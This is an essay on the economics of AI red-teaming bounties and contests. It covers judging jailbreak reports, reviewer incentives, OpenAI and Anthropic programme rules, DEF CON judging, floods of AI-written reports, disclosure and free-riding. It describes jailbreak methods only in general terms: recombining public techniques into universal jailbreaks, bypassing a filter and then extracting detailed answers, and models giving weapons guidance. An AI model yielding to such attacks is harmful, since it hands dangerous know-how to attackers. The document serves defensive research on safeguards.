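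Assigning one person to each area also means that if that person shirks, nobody searches the area. Putting two people on each of five areas would guard against this. But if each pair always found the same things, the weekly chance of a find would drop to 23 per cent, the smallest prize would rise to $44,200, and the contest would cost about $88,400 in total. One person on each of the same five areas would cost $49,100. The organizer could instead use the difference of about $39,300 to have her own staff spend a few days searching any area that has produced nothing.

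## Judging findings whose quality is hard to verify

Suppose a participant reports that he got a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. A court couldn't settle how serious the jailbreak is, and the organiser may not know either if nobody on her staff can tell whether the instructions would work. Finding out might take a chemist a week, while other reports wait.

The fixed prize in an interim-payment contest solves only the problem that a court can't verify the quality of a finding. It doesn't help the organiser judge findings more accurately or quickly.

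### Who gains from a rejection

Under a per-report bounty, the organiser saves money each time she rejects a report or marks it down. Say she pays $5,000 for a serious flaw and $250 for a minor one. Once she has read the report, she can fix the flaw however she rates it, so rating it minor saves her $4,750. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2020), in *Delegating performance evaluation*, cite the economist Malcomson, who argued in the 1980s that a promise to pay by results isn't credible if only the payer can see the results, because she would always claim afterwards that they were poor.

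OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, but OpenAI has discretion over whether to pay and how much, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. DIGIT reported that a few days after its launch in March 2026, the programme had rewarded two reports, with an average payment of $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, later counted six rewards, with a recent average of $250, the minimum payment.

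According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already robust, but another possibility is that OpenAI is reading its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is true because they don't see which reports OpenAI accepted or why. A company that wants researchers to come back has a reason to treat them fairly, but that reason is weaker if researchers can't see how it treated others.

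An organiser who must award $27,000 to someone saves no money by underrating the best finding. She could still give the prize to the wrong person, such as a friend or someone she hopes to hire. Publishing the winning entry would discourage this. If the entry is too dangerous to publish, she could let an outside observer read all the entries under an NDA.

### A reviewer who likes the participants

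Large organisers usually hand the judging to a reviewer, such as a safety team or a panel of experts. Letina and colleagues study a reviewer who can see how hard the workers try and cares about both their pay and the organiser's profit. The organiser doesn't know how lenient the reviewer is and can't pay him more for harsh verdicts, an arrangement most people would regard as a conflict of interest.

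The main result is that the sponsor should fix the whole set of payments in advance and let the reviewer decide only who gets which. If the reviewer's report could change the total, a generous reviewer would say whatever raised it, and a stingy one would say whatever lowered it. The sponsor also has to stop the reviewer from dividing the money equally, because an equal split would give nobody a reason to work.

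The best set of payments is an equal sum for everyone except one person, who gets nothing. For example, if ten hired red-teamers each have work costs of $1,000 a week, the organiser sets aside nine payments of about $1,111. If all ten work equally hard, the reviewer picks who goes unpaid at random, so each earns $1,000 on average. If one does less than the others, that person gets nothing.

If all ten idled, anyone who did slightly more than the rest would be sure of a payment, so idling wouldn't last. The organiser also caps the effort that counts, because otherwise people would keep trying to outdo each other to avoid last place.

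When people don't mind risk, this design costs the organiser no more than paying for effort directly. People who dislike risk will work less for the same money, which is why the design has a single loser instead of a single winner.

When red-teamers search for one decisive jailbreak, the reviewer mostly sees their results rather than their effort. The model fits better when a company hires a small team to show that a serious search found nothing and a supervisor reads the team's logs.

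The result also points to a weakness in the interim-payment contest. Although the final prize is fixed, the total payout depends on when a reviewer declares a find good enough, because the interim payments continue until then. In the ten-person example, the reviewer controls $10,000 a week. He could reject a good jailbreak to keep the participants paid, or accept a poor one to save the company money. The extra weeks would benefit only participants who were shirking, since the payments just cover the costs of those who search.

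The organiser should therefore decide herself when to stop, or give that decision to someone whose budget covers both the interim payments and the damage from a missed flaw.

### When quality takes time to show

A jailbreak that looks alarming may prove useless once a specialist tests the answers it produces. Zhao (2021), in *Dynamic Incentive Provision When Evaluation Takes Time*, studies an organiser who hires one researcher and can't evaluate his work until he stops. Evidence about whether he succeeded then arrives gradually. Waiting makes the organiser's judgement more accurate, but the researcher is less patient than she is, so she has to pay him more if she pays later.

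If the researcher knows whether he has succeeded, the best contract pays him regularly until he reports a success, then delays his reward until some time after the report. The regular payments discourage him from reporting a fake success, because a report ends them. They don't motivate him to work, because he receives them whether or not he works.

The value of the delay can be calculated from the ten-person example, where search costs $1,000 a week and has a 5 per cent chance of success each week. To justify that cost, a success has to be worth at least $20,000 more to the researcher than continuing without one. If a quick check accepts 90 per cent of genuine jailbreaks and 40 per cent of fakes, the reward has to be at least $40,000. At that reward, a fake would bring him $16,000 on average, so continuing honestly has to be worth at least $16,000 to him.

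Two months of testing might cut the acceptance rate for fakes to 10 per cent. The reward could then fall to $25,000 and the expected value of a fake to $2,500, not counting what the organiser adds to compensate for the wait. Zhao finds that the later the researcher reports a success, the larger his expected reward should be and the shorter the delay. The larger reward for later success also gives him a reason to keep working.

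Sometimes the researcher can't tell whether he has succeeded. For example, a participant without chemistry training may not know whether the recipe he extracted is correct. Such a researcher can't knowingly fake a success, but he may put off the work. In the basic version of this case, Zhao's organiser discourages delay by ending the project at an unpredictable time and paying him later if the evidence is good. In a stop-anytime contest, the chance that a rival will end the search also discourages delay.

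An interim-payment contest that pays the whole prize on the day it stops makes faking attractive. In the ten-person example, an honest participant expects to gain $2,700 beyond his costs. If a fake finding had more than a 10 per cent chance of fooling the organiser, he would expect to gain more by submitting it, even if she expelled him if it failed.

The organizer could pay the winner $7,000 when the contest stops and hold back $20,000 until she has finished testing the winning jailbreak. If it failed, she would still have to pay the $20,000 to someone else, because otherwise she would gain by failing it. If the money went to the participant with the next-best find, rivals would have a reason to look for faults in the winning jailbreak, which might save her some testing.

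### What the organiser's mistakes cost

An organiser who overrates a find stops the contest too soon. The ten-person contest has a 40 per cent chance of producing a qualifying find each week. Suppose that in a week without one, somebody has a 20 per cent chance of convincing her with a dud. About 23 per cent of contests would then end with her paying the prize for a dud and leaving the real flaw in place.

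If she underrates finds, the contest lasts longer. For example, if she fails to recognise half of the qualifying finds, the smallest prize that keeps everyone searching rises from $27,000 to about $49,100, because a shirker has less reason to fear that a rival will end the contest. The total cost rises from $52,000 to about $93,800.

Slow checking is also expensive, since two weeks cost $20,000 in interim payments. The sponsor could ask for the right to suspend payments while she checks, but then she could delay without paying, which the payments are supposed to prevent. A contract could allow her a single unpaid week for checking.

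She could also let the search continue while she checks the first find. Suppose a qualifying find is worth $200,000 and a dud is worth nothing. Another week of searching costs $10,000 in payments and brings a 40 per cent chance of a second find, which helps her only if the first is a dud. The extra week is worth paying for unless she is already at least 88 per cent sure that the first find qualifies, so if she is only 80 per cent sure, she should keep everyone searching.

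### How the DEF CON judges worked

The judges at the 2024 DEF CON contest had two days to assess 200 reports from 495 participants. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes their process and puts the total payout at $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The judges came from the Allen Institute for AI, which developed the target model, and its safety-testing partner, UL Research Institutes.

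The judges asked whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. They did quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reports showed only one instance of a known kind of failure. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so one bad answer doesn't prove that the model fails more often than its developer says.

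Participants found this standard frustrating, so the judges created two reward levels, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 reward, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped accepting them at that level.

Both the original standard and this change annoyed one security engineer who relied on jailbreaks. He later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 award for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues believe he wouldn't have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, higher standard. That is their impression of one person, but it is a reason to pay something for partial progress and to limit how often anyone can claim such payments.

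The judges also shaped what people submitted. The grand prize winner, writing for CSET, described having eight prompts that produced false legal information and being tempted to continue, but submitting the report because the model was slow. A judge replied that the top level required 20 prompts. The winner wrote 12 more, about other legal documents that didn't exist, and stopped. The larger sample was better evidence, but participants who know the required number have little reason to exceed it.

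Some harms were difficult to judge even with time and good evidence. An answer might be dangerous only if the user had bad intentions, and material taboo in one culture may be celebrated in another. The panel had legal experts to consult. If a company can't judge reports about some use of its model, McGregor and colleagues advise it to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it.

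While processing reports, the judges also discovered that they had set up the model's safety filter more permissively than they realised. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to try again and refuse, but didn't guarantee a refusal, and many reports reflected this. An organiser who had promised to stop at the first qualifying find might have paid out the whole prize because of her own set-up mistake.

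### How OpenAI limits what it has to judge

In 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts its programmes, excluded model-safety problems because they weren't separate bugs that engineers could fix directly. The Safety Bug Bounty now accepts some of them, mainly those that OpenAI can check and fix, but still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) requires a hijack of an AI agent to work at least half the time. A report must also point to clear steps that would address the problem, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

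These limits reduce the work of judging, but they steer participants towards the findings that are easiest to check. A jailbreak that produces new and dangerous advice could matter more than a hijack that leaks one person's calendar, even though only the hijack is eligible for the public bounty.

The result of a reproduction test such as the 50 per cent rule also depends on how many times the judge runs the attack. The table shows how often an attack would pass if the judge required success in at least half of 10 or 100 runs.

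| How often the attack really works | Chance of passing with 10 runs | Chance of passing with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Almost none |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | Almost certain |

If a judge tests each submission with ten runs, a participant who submits three near-copies of an attack that works 40 per cent of the time has a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one passed. A judge who uses short tests therefore has to limit resubmissions.

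The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the 50 per cent requirement far too high, because a flaw can do great damage even if it rarely works. An attacker who sends a malicious email to 1,000 people needs only a few of them to have vulnerable agents. The rule also excludes attacks that are unreliable but not flukes. For example, 20 successes in 200 runs would be good evidence that an attack works about 10 per cent of the time. According to the post, OpenAI does accept less reliable attacks if the harm is great and the participant can show that the success wasn't luck.

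OpenAI now pays participants in its Security Bug Bounty to make their findings easier to check. The revised rules of November 2026 multiply the reward by 1.15 for a high-quality report and by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. With a loyalty bonus, a $100,000 reward becomes $171,925, which implies that the top loyalty level adds another 15 per cent. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, for which the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577.

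The 15 per cent quality bonus adds $4,500 to a base reward of $30,000, enough to pay for several days of work on a reliable demonstration. It would have made little difference under the old rewards. In March, the programme's recent average reward was about $591, according to DIGIT, so the bonus would have been about $89.

OpenAI still decides which reports are good enough for the bonus, and its past decisions have drawn criticism. Punto Informatico mentions that researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

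The revision also reduces one reason to withhold a finding. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI will apply the new rates to reports still awaiting a reward and pay the difference on those it rewarded in the previous 30 days. If participants expect OpenAI to do the same at the next increase, they have less to gain by holding back a report until then.

### Floods of AI-written reports

AI tools have made reports much easier to write than to check. Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain curl, a free data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. From 2019, its bug bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The pressure* (2026) and earlier blog posts by curl's founder, Stenberg. More than 15 per cent of reports used to be genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026) describes a 16-hour period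 in which curl received seven reports, none of them valid.

As the share of genuine reports falls, each one costs more to find. If checking a report takes $200 worth of time, finding a genuine one costs about $1,300 when 15 per cent are genuine and $4,000 when 5 per cent are. The average reward at curl was about $1,150, so checking could easily have cost more than the rewards.

Stenberg ended curl's rewards in January 2026. Reports fell, but he had also moved curl to a different reporting platform, so ending the rewards might not have caused the drop. When curl returned to its old platform in March, still without rewards, reports rose to more than one a day, about twice the 2025 rate.

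These reports were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, says that junk is no longer a problem, although almost every report now involves AI. Ending the rewards may have deterred people who were sending junk, but better AI tools could also explain the change. The open-source projects Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties but saw no meaningful increase in reports while curl's were rising, so money alone doesn't explain the original increase.

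Good reports take time too. Stenberg was spending nearly all his days checking them, writing fixes and explaining the flaws to users. Halfway through one release cycle, the project had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record.

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty. It blamed a rise in automated submissions and said the vast majority were invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). Intel also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, but Intel hasn't confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason.

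All of these programmes dealt with conventional software bugs, which an engineer can often check by running the code. Judging a jailbreak may also require an expert to decide whether the answers are dangerous, so a similar flood could be harder to handle.

### Automated judges and planted flaws

The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests having a language model grade reports as a way to open bounties to more people. McGregor and colleagues report that at DEF CON, automated scoring without human labels "proved more confusing than useful". They most wished they had a tool that let participants label the model's answers themselves, for example as safe or unsafe.

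An organiser needs to know an automated judge's error rates before she relies on it. Planted flaws, which Gersbach and his co-authors studied as an addition to bug bounties, would help her measure them because she knows which reports are real. Suppose she writes 40 reports of planted flaws and 40 convincing fakes, and the judge accepts 36 of the real reports and 4 of the fakes. In this test, it wrongly rejects 10% of real reports and wrongly accepts 10% of fakes.

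If only 5 in every 100 reports are genuine, as at curl in 2025, a judge that accepts 90 per cent of genuine reports and 10 per cent of fakes will accept about 14 reports, of which only 4 or 5 are genuine. Paying automatically for every accepted report would waste most of the money. Used as a first filter, the judge would cut the human reviewers' work by 86 per cent but lose one genuine report in ten.

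The judge's performance would probably get worse once money depended on its decisions. If a fake report has a 10 per cent chance of being accepted and the judge's errors are independent, a participant who sends 20 variations has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. The organiser can reduce this risk by limiting entries, and she should have people check the accepted reports and a random sample of the rejected ones. Planted flaws may also be simpler than real ones, in which case the test would overstate the judge's accuracy.

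### Outsiders, deposits and reputation

Outside adjudicators are most useful when participants don't trust the organiser. Unlike the organiser, they don't save money by rejecting a report, so they make a per-report bounty more credible. They may still be lenient, and an organiser testing for weapons knowledge would have to find experts she trusts with the answers. Paying adjudicators a fixed fee for each report would avoid rewarding them for a particular verdict, though it might encourage them to rush.

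Deposits deter junk reports better when rewards are small. Suppose a junk report has a 5 per cent chance of fooling the judge, and its author loses a $100 deposit if it fails. With a $1,000 reward, he expects to win $50 and lose $95, so he won't send it. With a $30,000 reward, he expects to win $1,500, and the deposit hardly matters. Stenberg rejected charging for reports to curl because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

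Reputation systems give access or priority to people whose earlier reports were good. McGregor and colleagues recommend them after finding several reports at DEF CON whose data contradicted their claims. Judges could catch these contradictions with spot checks because the event's system had logged every prompt and answer. However, the reputation system on curl's reporting platform wasn't enough to keep junk reports out.

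Limiting the number of reports is simpler and doesn't depend on anyone's past record. In the ten-person contest, the organiser could let each participant have only one report under review at a time. She would never have more than ten waiting, and a participant who sent junk would delay his own next report. The limit could also delay a genuine find while the participant's earlier report was under review, so she should let participants replace a weaker report with a stronger one.

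## Free-riding on other people's findings

Participants can free-ride even when junk submissions are screened out. They can wait for another person's technique to become known, then submit genuine variants of it. They can also leave a laborious first step to a teammate or rival and join in for the step that earns a payment. Companies free-ride when they rely on flaws that a competitor paid to find.

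### Copying a known technique

Variants can be very cheap to produce. In July 2026, FAR.AI gathered more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that 1,500 combinations per model produced 448 distinct universal jailbreaks of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

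If SpaceXAI had promised $25,000 for every universal jailbreak, it would have owed $11.2 million for recombinations of techniques that anyone could look up. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company that has already dealt with the public techniques faces less risk from this kind of copying.

Copying also discourages people from looking for new techniques. Suppose ten participants have one week left to search, then a final day that is long enough to write up a variant but too short to search. Each can claim $5,000 once. A week of searching costs $1,000 and has a 25 per cent chance of producing a new technique. If the organiser keeps reports secret, each participant can expect to gain $250 by searching, so all ten search, and there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

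If she instead publishes each technique when it arrives, anyone who hasn't claimed by the last day can write a variant in $100 worth of time, with a 60 per cent chance that the judges accept it. Copying is therefore worth $2,900 once there is something to copy. If the other nine search, a participant who does nothing all week expects about $2,680. Searching would cost him $1,000 and add only about $580 to that amount, by giving him a one-in-four chance of $5,000 instead.

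They can't all wait, because then there would be nothing to copy. With these numbers, two people search while eight wait for them, and the chance of a find falls to 44 per cent.

The organiser could get all ten searching again by paying only $1,500 for a variant. A first-finder bonus of $1,700 for each new technique would also work but cost her more. Both require judges who can tell a variant from a new technique. Delaying publication until the contest ends avoids that requirement and leaves nothing to copy on the last day.

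A contest for one decisive break is less exposed to free-riding, because it ends with the first qualifying find and nobody gets paid for copying that find. Participants could still copy a find that the organiser had judged too weak to end the contest, if she told them about it.

Some variants are worth paying for. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes an attack on the programming language Ruby that Luke Jahnke built by chaining together pieces of existing code. The maintainers patched enough pieces to break that chain, so Jahnke built a new one from the unpatched ones. A variant that still works after a fix shows that the fix was too narrow. An organiser could therefore refuse variants until she has fixed the original flaw, then pay for any that still work.

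### What the rules let participants share

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty was a race, so participants had little to gain from copying each other. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each "novel" universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to biological questions, and Anthropic decides what counts. Participants may say they belong to the programme, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

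Anthropic has looser rules for jailbreaks that help with hacking. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a programme for Claude Fable 5. The programme doesn't pay, but anyone can use it without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

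| Programme | What it pays for | What a participant may share | What a copier could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 bio bounty | The first universal jailbreak | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings | Perhaps a small discretionary award |
| Anthropic: model safety bounty | Each novel universal jailbreak | Only that the programme exists and that he takes part | Little, as long as others keep the secret |
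| Barton-Cooper and Gleave: Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Nothing | The finding, once he and Anthropic agree the timing | Credit only |
| Gray Swan: 2025 contests | Mostly the number of breaks | Findings, from 30 days after the end | Little during the contest, more in later ones |

Delayed publication is normal for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers Anthropic's systems and websites, asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each of them.

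Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both look for jailbreaks, want something similar for dangerous model outputs. They would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected companies. They think Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biology because it came under more outside pressure over hacking, not because of how severe the risks are.

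Even a general description can help copiers, though. According to an account on Willison's weblog, the security firm Calif mistakenly published a video in October 2026 of an attack on the programming language PHP. The video revealed limited details, but it helped other people write working attacks sooner. A company should therefore finish its fix and check it against obvious variants before it lets anyone publish.

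### The case for sharing

Secrecy makes participants repeat each other's work, as the Linux developers found. Suppose a jailbreak requires a first discovery that takes each person 20 weeks on average. If ten people search independently, one of them will probably make it within about 2.5 weeks. If that person tells the others, they can all start on the next problem. If that person keeps it secret, most of the others will spend months on something a rival has already worked out.

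Defenders also learn about attacks sooner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If that is right, a company that hears about one attack early could stop many others. But its engineers need the examples themselves, and a company can share those privately.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks reflects both sides of the argument. In the accompanying post, Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But the scale gives a jailbreak technique the maximum score for how easily attackers can obtain it if the technique is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. For a weapons jailbreak, I expect private sharing with affected companies to capture most of the benefit.

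### Leaving the first step to someone else

If participants share the first discovery, each has less reason to be the one who makes it. For example, breaking a chatbot might require bypassing a filter and then getting detailed answers from the model behind it. Once someone bypasses the filter and tells the others how, everyone can compete for the prize.

*Experimentation in organizations* (Moroni, 2022) models a project of this kind. An organiser hires several equally able people to complete two tasks. Nobody can start the second task until somebody finishes the first, and either may be impossible. The organiser can't observe effort, but everyone sees who finishes a task and when. She can commit to any schedule of payments that never requires a worker to pay her.

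Even a single task gives people a reason to put off work. Suppose a flaw has a 50 per cent chance of existing, and a week of searching costs $1,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. In the first week, a searcher needs a reward of $10,000 to break even on average. After a fruitless week, the probability that the flaw exists drops to about 44 per cent, so the reward has to rise to $11,250.

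Someone who secretly did nothing in the first week hasn't seen his own search fail. He still puts the probability at 50 per cent, so he expects to make $125 from searching in the second week. To stop him from waiting, the organiser has to offer $11,250 from the start. Moroni calls this kind of extra pay a procrastination rent.

Procrastination rents grow with the length of the search, so the organiser saves money by ending it early. In Moroni's one-task model, *n* people together do *n*/(*n* + 1) of the efficient amount of work, which is half for one person and 91 per cent for ten. The share rises with the number of people because rivals discourage delay.

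With two tasks, there is also a temptation to let someone else finish the first one. People expect to earn procrastination rents in the second task, and they can get there without having worked on the first. The organiser must therefore raise the reward for finishing the first task:

smallest total reward = reward for a one-task search + what a participant would expect to earn by idling through the first task

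Moroni calls the added part a free-riding rent in *Experimentation in Organizations* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, and a public good rent in the 2022 version. The total reward includes whatever the finisher expects to gain from the second task, so some of it doesn't have to be cash.

For example, suppose two patient participants are working on a first step that they know is possible. A week of work costs each of them $1,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of success. On its own, this step would require a $20,000 reward. But when either of them finishes it, both go on to the second step, where each expects to make $2,000 beyond his costs. Someone who idles will get that $2,000 eventually, so the finisher's total reward has to be $22,000. He expects $2,000 of it from the second step, and the organiser pays the other $20,000 as a bonus. If only the finisher could go on, an $18,000 bonus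 would be enough.

The organiser therefore has a reason to treat the finisher better in the second task. Moroni finds that giving the finisher more time to search is better than giving him an equally valuable cash bonus, because the organiser also benefits from the extra search. In Moroni's model, when the finisher also needs a cash bonus, the organiser lets him search for as long as is efficient and makes the others stop sooner. The later the first task is finished, the less time the others get.

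### Why the best contract may leave someone out

The organiser may keep some people out of the first task, even though everyone is equally able. When more people work on it, somebody is likely to finish sooner, so idling becomes more attractive. In the example, a participant working alone would have nobody to wait for, and an $18,000 bonus would make him work. But the first task would then take 20 weeks on average instead of about ten.

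In Moroni's model, excluding some people from the first task is more likely to be worthwhile when that task will probably succeed but has little value of its own, and the second is uncertain but very valuable. The people left out can join for the second task. Adding people to the last task always helps if recruiting them costs nothing, because they have no later reward to wait for.

This problem is harder with teams, because the organiser sees only a joint entry. Moroni describes a related model by the economists Bonatti and Hörner in which the organiser can't tell who succeeded. Free-riding does so much harm in that model that the organiser prefers to have one person do the project.

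Suppose a team of five will split a $50,000 prize equally, and one member could spend a week on a tedious first step that raises the team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The work is worth $5,000 to the team but only $1,000 to him. If his time costs $1,500, he will hope that someone else does it. A team whose members trust each other might agree to give a larger share to whoever does the work, but the organiser can't count on that.

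### What interim payments add to the problem

Moroni's organiser can do just as well without weekly payments, by paying people only at the start and when somebody finishes a task. Unlike Benkert and Letina's organiser, she doesn't need weekly payments to make her stop at the right time, because she can commit to the whole contract in advance and everyone can see a success.

Moroni doesn't analyse constant interim payments, but her reasoning implies that they would make people more likely to wait for someone else to finish the first step. Suppose each of the example's two participants receives $1,000 a week until somebody finishes the first step. Someone who idles can expect to collect $20,000 over the 20 weeks that his rival takes on average, and then $2,000 from the second step. The smallest bonus that keeps both working doubles from $20,000 to $40,000.

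Benkert and Letina's design offers its only prize at the end, with no bonus for the first step. A participant who gets past the filter and announces it helps his rivals as much as himself. He would do better to say nothing and work on the second step alone. The organiser can allow this and accept that several people will repeat the first step, or pay for that step separately.

A race would often suit the first step, because "a request that the filter fails to block" is easier to define than a serious jailbreak. The organiser could start interim payments after somebody wins the race, when participants have no later step to wait for. She could also give the winner a week's head start before telling the others how he did it. Moroni suggests something similar for a government contest to develop a vaccine, in which early winners receive prizes for intermediate discoveries and better terms in later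 stages.

Such a contest would still need a final prize large enough to deter shirking in the second step. If the organiser couldn't clearly separate the two steps, participants would argue over who had completed the first step.

### Keeping a find for use elsewhere

A participant may also hold back a finding because it is worth more outside the contest. Suppose someone in the ten-person contest has a jailbreak that could win the $27,000 final prize. A contest next month offers $40,000 for a similar finding, but reporting the jailbreak now would make it useless there. He does better by waiting if he thinks his chance of winning the later prize is at least 68 per cent.

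Letting people report the same jailbreak to several companies would reduce this conflict without any company having to raise its reward. OpenAI's standing bounty offers $50,000 for a biological jailbreak and Anthropic's offers up to $35,000. If one technique worked on both models, 100 hours of work with a 10 per cent chance of success would be worth up to $85 an hour, compared with $50 from OpenAI alone. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the NDAs don't clearly permit reports to a second company. A cautious finder may therefore report to only one, leaving the other company's model vulnerable.

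Some people might sell a jailbreak instead. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may turn to a black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report one. There is at least a market for AI systems that don't refuse requests. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes Luciferus, a service advertised on a hacking forum for $35 to $75 a month. Researchers at Sophos asked it for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. It supplied source code, which they didn't test.

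At $55 a month, a seller would need about 76 subscribers for a year to take in $50,000. A jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude would also lose its value once the company fixed it, whereas Luciferus has no safeguards to restore. So a large bounty probably competes well with selling a jailbreak that gives ordinary hacking help. These prices are a poor guide to what someone might pay for a rare jailbreak that provides usable weapons instructions.

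Reputation can be worth more than either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X, and that Hacker News comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty were largely critical, partly because of its NDA. Someone who wants to work as a security researcher gains little from a discovery he can never mention. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's relaunched Arena gives participants training certificates and may invite the best of them to work on real testing projects. A company could offer similar credentials without revealing any jailbreak.

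### When companies rely on each other's searches

One company's contest can also benefit its competitors. Suppose a contest costs $100,000 and produces findings worth $60,000 to each of four companies. No company would pay for it alone, although the findings are worth $240,000 to the four together. If they split the cost, each pays $25,000 and comes out $35,000 ahead. But each would prefer that the other three pay and share the results with it.

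Pooled sponsorship partly addresses this problem. The four sponsors of Gray Swan's $300,000 contest would pay $75,000 each if they split the prizes equally. A pool could encourage companies to join by giving sponsors the full attacks and everyone else only a general summary.

A jointly funded interim-payment contest would need a rule about who can stop it. Suppose four sponsors split weekly payments of $10,000 equally, and one of them expects to gain $4,000 from another week while the others expect to gain nothing. That sponsor would vote to continue because its share is only $2,500, even though the extra week isn't worth its total cost. A sponsor who wants to continue after the others want to stop should therefore pay the full weekly amount.

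Companies also benefit from searches that governments pay for. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Later that month, FAR.AI combined public techniques and found none in the same model. OpenAI may have fixed some flaws in between, but the difference suggests that experts can also find flaws that cheap copying of public techniques misses.

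Some companies pay for searches that mostly help others. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, whose software its competitors can also use (Anthropic, 2026). Sharing a finding protects nobody until someone acts on it, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12 per cent.

The jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok and Gemini used techniques that other leading developers already defended against, according to its press release. xAI and Google had not made full use of knowledge that was freely available to them, so a lack of sharing can't fully explain why safeguards are uneven.

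Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them on one scale and notify every affected company at once. Finders would receive a bounty and could publish after a limited delay. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company took to fix its flaws. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

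Companies have started to build some of the other parts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working with Anthropic on its severity scale. A common scale would make it easier to pool prizes, because sponsors could agree in advance on how much each kind of jailbreak is worth.

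The proposed way of funding the clearinghouse would bring free-riding back. Participating companies would pay for the bounties, but every affected company would receive warnings, so a company could stay out and still learn about its flaws. Refusing to warn such companies would leave their users exposed. A compulsory charge on all large developers would therefore probably work better than voluntary contributions.

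Even a well-funded clearinghouse would depend on companies responding to its warnings. Barton-Cooper says he emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may have a reason to leave such reports unanswered, since a written record could later help someone sue them.

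## Deciding what participants learn, and when to give up

Barton-Cooper had a jailbreak to report, but in many contests weeks go by without one, and nobody knows whether there is no serious break to find or the participants have been unlucky. Participants who suspect there is nothing to find will stop searching, and how soon they suspect it depends partly on what the organiser tells them.

### What a fruitless search proves

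Halac and colleagues give a formula for how far a fruitless search should lower the probability that a break exists. Let *p*₀ be the probability at the start, λ the rate at which a participant-week of search finds the break if there is one, and *A* the number of participant-weeks that people really searched:

*p* = *p*₀e^(−λ*A*) / (*p*₀e^(−λ*A*) + 1 − *p*₀)

Suppose the organiser starts with a 50 per cent probability that a break exists, and the success rate is 5 per cent per participant-week. If ten people search for four weeks and find nothing, *A* is 40, e^(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability falls to 0.135/1.135, or about 12 per cent.

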